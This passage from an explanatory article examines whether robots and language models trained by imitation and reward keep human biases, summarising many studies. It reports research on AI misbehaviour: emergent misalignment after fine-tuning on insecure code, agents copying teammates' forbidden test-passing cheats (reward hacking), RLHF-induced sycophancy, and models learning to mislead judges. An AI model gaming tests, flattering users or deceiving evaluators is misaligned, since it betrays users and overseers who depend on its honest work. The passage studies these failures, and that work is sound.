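| Task | Imitation from images | Imitation from 3D data | After batch training | After final practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing an orange in a juicer | 78 | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Pouring | 42 | 48 | 92 | 100 |
| Folding a box | 12 | 48 | 96 | 100 |
| Average of eight tasks | 45.3 | 67.8 | 91.8 | 100 |

Most of the final results come from 50 trials per task. A robot that failed 2% of the time would still have a 36% chance of 50 successes in a row, so a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures. The improvement over imitation, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

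Lei and colleagues write that imitation inherits human inefficiencies, biases and occasional errors. Their experiments can test one systematic bias, slowness. Remote operators tend to move slowly and cautiously because they see and control the robot with a delay. The reward included a small penalty for every step, and successful box folding took 832 steps with the fastest reward-trained version, compared with 1,266 with the image-based policy trained by imitation. In a block-pushing task, the robot succeeded 20 times and the expert who had provided the demonstrations succeeded 17 times in the same amount of time. The expert was working by remote control, so this result doesn't show that the robot would beat a person using their hands.

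The trained policy kept another fault from the demonstrations: sudden jumps between poses when robots removed oranges from the juicer. The software that converts hand positions into joint angles caused these jumps, and a faster version of the policy made them worse. For safety reasons, the researchers did not test that version on this task.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used practice to improve a much larger model at the company Physical Intelligence. The model had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. For each new task, their method works as follows:

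1. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take control to correct it.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. A program uses these predictions to label each recorded action as having a positive or negative advantage.
4. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels. When the robot works, the engineers give the policy the positive label, so that it produces the better kind of action.

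Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. But the method labels every human correction as positive, assuming that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts are inconsistent, so a correction could teach the robot an expert's bad habit.

They also tried to remove one specific fault. From a difficult starting position, the robot often failed to fold a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up that way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The fault went away because somebody had noticed it and made the reward depend on the collar, whereas a reward that accepted any neat fold would not have corrected it.

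### Tasks that still need demonstrations

In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026) tested reward training with and without demonstrations on teams of simulated robots. Their method first trains a clone to imitate a demonstrator who controls one robot at a time. During reward training, the clone and the learner each propose an action for every robot, and the method chooses between them using networks that estimate future reward. It also trains the learner to act more like the clone, mainly where those networks rate the clone's action higher.

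These are the average final scores, where higher is better and each task has its own scale:

| Task | Demonstrator | Clone | Reward without demonstrations | Reward with the clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach separate goals | −17.9 | −48.7 | −43.9 | −20.9 |
| Steer a ball along a corridor | −71.2 | −137.5 | −194.6 | −68.9 |
| Lift a package on a beam | 0.372 | 0.287 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| Push a package to a goal | 37.2 | 15.7 | −0.05 | 21.3 |

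The new method beat its demonstrator on two tasks, so the demonstrations did not limit it to the demonstrator's level. Without demonstrations, the learner never reached even the clone's level on three of the four tasks, where it had to complete a long or coordinated sequence before it received any useful reward. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a learner that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. A clone that is right 80% of the time will succeed in 11% of attempts, so reward training has successes to learn from and can improve on the clone.

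The quality of the demonstrations continued to matter after reward training. For the corridor task, the researchers compared their scripted demonstrator with one of their own, who used a gamepad and reached the goal in only 13 of 24 attempts. The clone of the person scored −143.4, almost as good as the script's clone at −137.5. After reward training, the scores were −87.7 and −68.9, tripling the gap. The learner had improved greatly on the person's demonstrations, but some of their effects remained at the end of training. With one person and one task, the experiment cannot show how common this is.

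The number of attempts needed for training is a further obstacle on physical robots. Gao and colleagues note that the usual online methods need many samples to train large robot models and can be unstable. A learned model of the world can supply extra practice, but a policy may exploit the model's errors and appear better than it is.

A language model can produce any number of essays, but no program can reliably check which are good. For writing and similar tasks, DeepSeek trained R1 on human-annotated examples and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because it had found that longer training against a model of people's preferences could lead to reward hacking.

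### The dispute over copying people

Demis Hassabis and David Silver, two of AlphaGo Zero's creators at DeepMind, wrote in a blog post quoted by Scientific American that the system's technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Silver made a broader case in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, written with Richard Sutton, a co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that human data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made, and that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

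Silver and Sutton also argue that a system that learns to reason from human thought may inherit people's false assumptions. One trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, and Silver and Sutton propose that machines do the same.

At a conference in Macau in December 2026, two Chinese robotics founders disagreed about whether robots should learn from human behavior, as Gordon (2026) reported in *China’s robotics sector is split on how to best train machines*. Tianlan Shao of Mech-Mind Robotics called it "a hoax that robots learn from human behavior" and said that 99% of the ability behind impressive robots comes from elsewhere. He pointed to chess, where the best programs did not need human games. Michael Hsu of PaXini AI, which makes touch sensors for robots, replied that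 recorded human actions are the fastest way to train a machine and that reinforcement learning is very slow. Industry practice is closer to Hsu's view. Most companies train humanoid robots by having people operate them remotely, and use reinforcement learning mainly for walking and balance, which robots can practise cheaply in simulation.

The training times for Lei and colleagues' robots give both founders some support. Demonstrations took 12.5 hours, about 13% of the data-collection time, and the better clones already succeeded in 68% of trials. About 85 more hours of practice raised the average to 100%. Copying was the quickest way to get a competent robot, as Hsu argued, but it left the robot well short of its final performance. Shao's claim that robots do not learn from human behaviour is much harder to reconcile with these results. The chess comparison also leaves out the reward, which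 follows from the rules in chess but depended on a person's judgement when Lei and colleagues' robots folded a towel.

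## Do language models keep human biases after reward training?

Language models learn first by copying people and then from rewards. In *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, most of which people wrote. In *supervised fine-tuning*, also called instruction tuning, it learns to predict good answers to many kinds of request. Developers select these answers, which people or other models wrote. Both stages use the cloning objective. Reward training comes last, and its reward comes either from a model of people's preferences or from a check of the result. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero but still needed pretraining.

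A language model starts reward training having learned to imitate human writing, including the errors that human writers share. Whether it keeps those errors depends on what the reward covers and how far training lets the model move away from what it copied.

### Popular falsehoods

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans showed in *TruthfulQA* (2021) how imitation can make a model less truthful. They wrote 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite a popular but false answer. They called these answers *imitative falsehoods*, because a model that predicts human text well will give them a high probability. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. The 58% figure probably exaggerates the problem, because for about half of the questions the researchers first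 tested candidates on GPT-3, one of the models in the study, and discarded most of those it got right.

These results are out of date. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) found that the pretrained model did only slightly better on these questions than its predecessor, but improved a lot after training on human feedback. Current models seldom repeat such well-known myths, although the questions have been public for years and models may have learned the answers directly. Text from the internet contains both the myth about coughing and its correction, so later training only had to make the correction more likely.

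### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Cognitive biases are harder to trace because no single sentence in the training text states them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which of the two copying stages produces them. They measured each bias with pairs of questions. For anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, one question asks how much of a budget the model would allocate to some purpose, and the other asks the same thing after first asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. A positive score means the model shifts in the same direction as people do.

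The researchers chose two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose biases had diverged after fine-tuning on different data. One test measured *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. On valid arguments, fine-tuning moved OLMo's score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. Either the pretrained models or the fine-tuning data could have caused the difference.

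To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning data, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on its own data and on the other's, three times each with different random seeds. They then scored every resulting model on 32 biases and checked which models had similar scores. If fine-tuning data caused the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores whatever their pretraining.

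Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well groups separate, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random grouping averaged 0.014. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets. They concluded that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies how those biases appear.

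The experiment supports that ranking, but a score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so their different biases may not all come from their pretraining text. Both models had belief-bias scores close to zero before fine-tuning, which Itzhak and colleagues explain by assuming that pretraining leaves a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out. They did not measure that latent bias. Their experiment swaps one set of examples for another, so it does not test whether rewards would have changed the biases more.

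### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples can still change a model's behavior far beyond the task it was trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole the user had not asked for. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice in ordinary conversation and said that AI should enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

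A second set of examples contained the same kind of code, but the users said they needed it for a computer security class. Models trained on this set did not develop the broader misconduct, so the code alone did not cause it. A likely explanation is that secretly harming a user is typical of a malicious writer, and training on the first set made the model more like such a writer in general.

In the stop sign example, the frequencies in the driving log determine what a perfect clone does in the recorded situations, but its behaviour elsewhere depends on how the network generalises from them. One bad habit in the demonstrations may therefore cause several other faults, including some that no demonstrator showed, and removing it may prevent them.

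### Training close to a reference policy

Reward training could in principle remove all of these habits. In practice, developers often hold the model close to a *reference policy*, the imitation-trained model from which it started. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀).

The first term is the average reward r(y) over the model's answers y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the reference policy π₀, and β sets how heavily training penalises it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that developers include the penalty because, without it, the best policy gives all its probability to the answers with the highest reward, even if there is only one, and the model loses the variety of ordinary language. The penalty can also guard against reward hacking.

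The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting the derivative for each answer's probability to zero, while keeping the total probability at 1:

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

The constant λ is the same for every answer, so solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

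where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues read this as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. The starting belief, in this case, comes from imitating people.

Suppose imitation has left a model giving a biased answer with probability 0.9 and the right answer with probability 0.1, and only the right answer earns a reward of 1. With β = 1, the right answer's weight becomes 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 while the biased answer's stays at 0.9, so the right answer's probability is 0.27/1.17 ≈ 0.23. The model still gives the biased answer 77% of the time, even though the reward is perfect and training has fully succeeded. Always giving the right answer would raise the average reward by 0.9 but incur a penalty of log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3. With β = 0.1, that penalty falls to 0.23, and the trained model almost always gives the right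 answer.

The result also depends on how likely the right answer was at the start:

| β | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at one in a million | Starting at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.000003 | 0 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.05 | over 0.999 | 0.998 | 0 |

An answer with zero reference probability never appears, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that standard language models give every token some probability, so no permitted answer starts at exactly zero. In practice, though, an answer can be so unlikely that it never turns up during training, and the reward then cannot reinforce it, as happened with R1-Zero on very hard questions.

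When two answers earn the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was after imitation. Suppose a model solves arithmetic problems about a surgeon, calls the surgeon "he" in 90% of its solutions and "she" in 10%, and is equally accurate in both. Rewarding the correct number leaves that split unchanged for every value of β. Potential-based shaping had the same limitation in the example of the driver who gave way to white pedestrians more readily.

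Training can also fail to reach the policy in the formula. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a network cannot represent that policy exactly, a small β can push it towards a few valid answers and away from the rest. The model could then call the surgeon "he" every time. A lower β helps a model give fewer wrong answers, but it can also make an unrewarded habit more consistent, as a lower temperature does in a clone.

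### Can reward training go beyond the base model?

Researchers can test the practical limit in mathematics and programming, where they can check large numbers of answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 detects abilities that a single attempt usually misses.

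The reward-trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version did. Researchers also read one base model's answers to the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

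Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training helped models find solutions they could already produce but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both were given, because DeepSeek-R1 was a much stronger model than the one being trained.

In their own comparison of training algorithms, Yue and colleagues left out the penalty for leaving the reference policy, so it was not the main reason for the limit. Adding a small penalty made little difference to success on the first attempt but lowered pass@128 considerably.

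Later studies found the same imbalance. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues gave models up to thousands of attempts per question. One reward-trained model solved 48 questions that its base model could not, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. Reward training can still be very useful for problems the base model can already solve. The reward-trained model's predecessor coloured difficult graphs correctly on the first attempt 96% of the time, up from 12% for the base model, although both models solved every graph when given 2,048 attempts.

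Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 reward-trained models, all trained from models that could already reason at length. Part of their improvement came from finishing within the token limit, and much of the rest from answering correctly more often. Solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the reward-trained models had solved, and only 3.5% of these successes held up.

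Other researchers have trained models past this limit by making rare answers easier to reach. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used puzzles in an invented programming language. Their base model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each, and training that rewarded only programs that passed every test did not improve it. They then gave partial credit for each test passed, and switched back to the stricter reward once the model had made some progress. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then improved suddenly and eventually solved them all.

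Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why such different results can all be right. They pretrained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems with two to ten operations, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reward training did not raise pass@128 on problems within that range, but it did on longer problems when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which made them slightly too hard for the model. Reward training also carried skills over to a new type of setting when that setting made up 1% of the relevant pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or less.

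A little imitation can supply that starting probability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) selected 20 problems near the edge of a model's range in each round and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions before returning to rewards. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models', whereas ordinary reward training had lowered it by 0.5. Scale may also help. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a reward-trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base on AIME problems at every number of attempts tested. None of these studies trained a larger model, so they do not show the limit for the strongest current systems.

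For most human biases, the base model can already produce the unbiased answer. In an anchoring question, that answer is another number on the scale, and a model will usually produce it some of the time. A reward that specifically favored this answer could therefore make it the model's most common answer, but rewards for correct mathematics or working code do not specifically favor it.

### Cognitive biases in reasoning models

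Reward training on mathematics might still reduce these biases indirectly, if it taught models to think carefully about everything. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this idea on seven models from four families. The questions were 30 management decisions covering six biases, in the same paired form that Itzhak and colleagues used. Kraishan compared models that reason before answering with versions that answer directly, and recorded how many tokens each model used for reasoning.

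The reasoning models' average bias, ignoring its direction, was slightly larger in all four families, though the overall difference of 0.031 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.157). Bias also did not reliably shrink as models reasoned for longer.

Only anchoring clearly followed the human pattern, with a score of +0.163. The irrelevant number moved the average answer by about 1.6 points on an 11-point scale. *Framing*, in which wording changes a choice between equivalent options, scored −0.336, meaning that wording shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction from people's. Kraishan suggests that training on people's preferences may have overcorrected some human biases. If so, a test that covers only human errors will miss the new ones. The results for the other four biases are uncertain because there were only five questions per bias.

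The study tests the effect of reasoning more directly than the effect of reward training. In two of the four model families, Kraishan switched reasoning on and off within a single model, so both modes had the same reward training. In the other two, Kraishan compared separately trained models, and DeepSeek's direct-answer model had also received some reward training.

Evidence from other tests is mixed. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) gave 45 models questions such as whether to choose a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate or one with an 83% success rate. The first has the better record, but the wording favors the second. Models gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. According to Kraishan, two reasoning models in that study resisted framing better than others but had no similar advantage on the other biases. In simulated price negotiations,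 however, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that reasoning reduced anchoring.

The type of question may explain some of the disagreement. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports that larger models become more rational on questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, but more like people on questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk. Belief questions often have a correct answer that training can reward, while many preference questions do not. This fits the formula, although the study compared models of different sizes and did not isolate the effect of reward training. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models choose the option with the highest expected gain by default, but that their choices shift as people's do when researchers induce emotions.

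A direct test would measure the same biases in one model just before and just after reward training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) comes close. It used saved versions of the model Tülu 3 to follow quirks learned from fine-tuning examples through two later stages, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and then training with verifiable rewards. Some quirks grew stronger and others weaker, with no clear pattern, but they generally did not disappear. The quirks were accidents of the dataset, not known human biases, so this shows only that habits learned by imitation can survive reward training.

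### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

A language model can also imitate others while it works, without any change to its parameters. The text in its context is part of the state, so a policy that behaves well with an empty context may behave differently when the context shows what someone else did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, each a copy of a released model.

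The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could pass that test only by writing code that produced the wrong result it expected, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which labelled code that passed the tests as accepted. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

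In one experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The agents seem to have copied the idea rather than the text, since every cheat was original code in the experiment where Vaid checked. Approval also affected how often agents cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with one added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Telling single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 out of 68 to 30 out of 68, even before anyone had cheated.

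Vaid compares this with research on people, who are more likely to break rules after seeing others do so with approval. Models might have learned this conformity from human text, much as they can learn to agree with whatever a user says. But the cheat also gave the agents a method that worked when every honest solution had failed. That would explain why many still copied it after a rejection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The experiments do not show how much each cause contributes, or whether either comes from people.

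Agents could keep cheating after the example was gone. Those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. The rate fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if the cheat had not yet been accepted. After the warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied an accepted one.

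One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It had learned from human text like the others, so learning from human text does not make copying inevitable. Vaid suggests that differences in later training may explain part of the gap. But this was the only Anthropic model in the study, and another 2026 study that Vaid cites found the opposite order, with the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

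## What biases enter when people supply the reward?

When no program can reliably check the results of a task, such as writing an essay, developers rely on people. They often ask for judgements instead of demonstrations because people can recognise better work than they can produce. A passenger who has never driven can still tell a smooth stop from a jerky one. A learner trained on such judgements could become more skilled than the people who made them, but it could also learn any biases in them.

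### Judging summaries instead of writing them

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested this idea on posts from the website Reddit, whose authors had added short summaries of their own. The researchers first trained language models to imitate those summaries. They then trained some of the models further:

1. Show people pairs of summaries of the same post and ask which is better.
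2. Train a reward model to predict their choices.
3. Use reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model.

The reward model gives each summary a score, and training fits these scores to people's choices with the formula that T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations. If 60 out of 100 people prefer one summary to another, the best-fitting scores differ by log(60/40) ≈ 0.4. This difference doesn't depend on why people chose as they did, so a taste that the judges share raises a summary's score just as quality does.

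In 61% of comparisons, people preferred summaries by a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit authors' own. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the authors, was preferred in 43%. This shows that training on people's judgements can make a model better than the examples it first copied. It doesn't show that the models beat the best human work, because the authors were ordinary Reddit users. The procedure, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), became a standard way to train general-purpose assistants.

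Some of the improvement came from the reward-trained models writing longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered their win rate by about 5 percentage points, leaving the largest model at about 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size. However, a longer summary can cover more of the post, so the judges' preference for length was not necessarily a mistake.

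In an earlier project, hired judges liked summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their judges detailed instructions and regular feedback. These judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Such supervision reduces careless choices but also brings the reward closer to the researchers' taste.

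### Scoring a learner while it acts

The passenger with two buttons in the stop-sign example scores actions as they happen. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied this kind of training using TAMER, a framework that fits a model to predict the person's score for each action in each state. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads each button press over the last few actions. The learner picks the action with the highest predicted score and ignores what might follow, which amounts to a discount factor γ of 0.

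People usually praise more than they punish. In earlier sessions with Tetris and a simulated car that had to climb a hill, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their learners could not clear ten lines in a game.

This generosity does little harm if the learner considers only the next score and the right action gets the most praise. But a learner that plans ahead can do better by never reaching the goal, because reaching it ends the task and the praise. With a discount factor of γ, endlessly repeating a loop that earns half a point per step is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 points at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles exploited the same kind of loop in a reward its designers had written.

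Knox and Stone trained new learners on the models of 19 people's scores from the hill-climbing task. At γ = 1, all 19 learners ended with the worst possible performance. But the people had trained short-sighted learners, and might have scored far-sighted ones differently. So in a second experiment, people trained a robot to cross a small maze at the same γ that the researchers were testing. Performance again fell as γ rose, and 86.6% of trainers created at least one loop with a positive total reward. At each γ, the robots that never reached the goal had received the highest ratios of praise to punishment.

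Making the learner short-sighted avoids these loops, but the learner then depends on its trainer's opinion of every action. A far-sighted learner can work out where the trainer wants it to go, and may find a route that the trainer did not know. Knox and Stone made far-sighted learning practical by sending the robot back to the start whenever it reached the goal, so that arriving no longer ended its chance of praise. Performance was then generally good at every γ below 1. This worked less well when the learner mainly updated its estimates for states near its current position, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do.

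People also score an action relative to what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing a forbidden area. For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well. In the third, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well.

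A fixed reward function cannot give the same step different scores, but an advantage can, because it depends on the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose driving through a stop sign is worth 0, rolling through slowly 5 and stopping 10. Rolling through then has an advantage of +5 for a car that always drives through and −5 for one that always stops. A passenger who praises the first car for rolling through and scolds the second is therefore consistent.

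MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses each score as an estimate of the advantage. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes, whereas TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. In another test, one mild reward for staying still made the TAMER robot move, because the reward was weaker than earlier ones. These were demonstrations by an expert trainer, so they don't show how well either method works for the public.

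### Praise as a message

Ho, Cushman and colleagues offer an explanation for the loops in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. People use praise to tell a learner that an action was correct, but a reinforcement learner treats praise as a reward to collect. To test this, they asked people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each person watched 24 dogs take one step each and responded to each step with anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

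The scores of 36 of 39 people contained at least one *positive reward cycle*, a loop that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain. Each step was scored from −1 to 1, and one six-step loop up the path and back through the garden earned a dog 1.20 points on average.

Praise and punishment almost exactly balanced in this experiment, so generosity does not explain the cycles. They arose because people rewarded each correct step along the path, which let a dog go back and earn praise for the same step again. A potential-based reward would deduct on the way back what it had added on the way out, but people don't naturally score this way.

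People could have broken the cycles by withholding praise for steps the dog had already learned. In a later experiment, people watched one dog improve and reduced their praise. After seven days of perfect behaviour in the game, the six-step loop no longer produced a clear net gain in reward, but people were still rewarding steps along the way.

Ho and colleagues then had people train working algorithms. Some maximised reward, while others treated each reward as evidence about the behaviour the person wanted. People were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the second kind. The reward maximisers learned to stay on the path but often collected praise there without entering the house, and their trainers didn't respond by praising them less. *Reinforcement learning with human teachers* reports another mismatch, in which untrained people also used rewards to guide what a simulated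 robot should do next.

Policy shaping treats praise as evidence that an action is good, counting judgements as votes much as Wu and Lin's method does. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, assumed that each judgement was right 70% of the time, so an action has a 70% chance of being good after one approval and a 93% chance after three. The learner multiplies this chance by the probability it would have given the action based on its own experience of the game's reward. Praise affects which actions the learner tries but never adds to its return, so collecting praise cannot become its goal.

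Twenty-six people judged recorded moves in the game Pac-Man. On one board, learners using these judgements averaged 462 points over 1,000 games, compared with 444 for learners using judgements from a program that knew one winning strategy, and 426 for learners without a teacher. The human judgements may have worked better because people approved of several good strategies, while the program marked every departure from its own as wrong.

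The method assumes that a person's errors are independent, but Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges an action once may misjudge it again.

### Agreement, length and confidence

People who judge written answers have other biases. The best studied is a preference for *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with users or flatters them when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons of answers that the AI company Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. It fitted a formula to predict people's choices from features of the answers. Other things being equal, people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, but also truthful ones.

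Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, classified users' claims as well as the answers. They examined three sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, from Anthropic's crowdworkers; Chatbot Arena, from visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, from people in five countries.

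| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference | Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, both answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was modest overall and often strongest where the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morality or relationships, while the Community Alignment judges slightly favoured disagreement. The bias therefore depends on who judges, what they judge and what instructions they receive.

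There is less direct evidence about length and confidence. Besides Stiennon and colleagues' measurements, there are studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy, and a model that learned from votes on question-and-answer sites to write longer but worse answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites both.

Judges may find these biases hard to notice in themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Comparing judges with one another may not reveal the biases either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that strain from shared working conditions could shift many judges' choices in the same direction. The judges would still agree with each other, so the usual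 quality checks would miss the shift.

### How training amplifies a small preference

When answers in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. If judges show the same preference when a user states a false belief, and a model starts out equally likely to agree or to correct the user, the reward for agreeing is higher by log(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36. With a penalty of β = 1 for leaving the reference policy, the trained model agrees 59% of the time, as often as the judges preferred. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, it agrees 97% of the time.

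Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, when training pressure is weak, agreement with false beliefs increases if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to cause the increase.

To test this, the researchers took factual questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the kept answers agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less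 often on the others.

These results are compatible with the small averages Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. A reward model can score correction higher overall and still score agreement higher on a third of questions, and optimisation strengthens both tendencies. Shapira and colleagues also found that a fully reward-trained model was more sycophantic than the model it started from.

### Learning to convince the judges

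Judges can also favour wrong answers because they cannot find the mistakes. Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. They then asked people to check the results, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

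| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' errors before training | Judges' errors after training |
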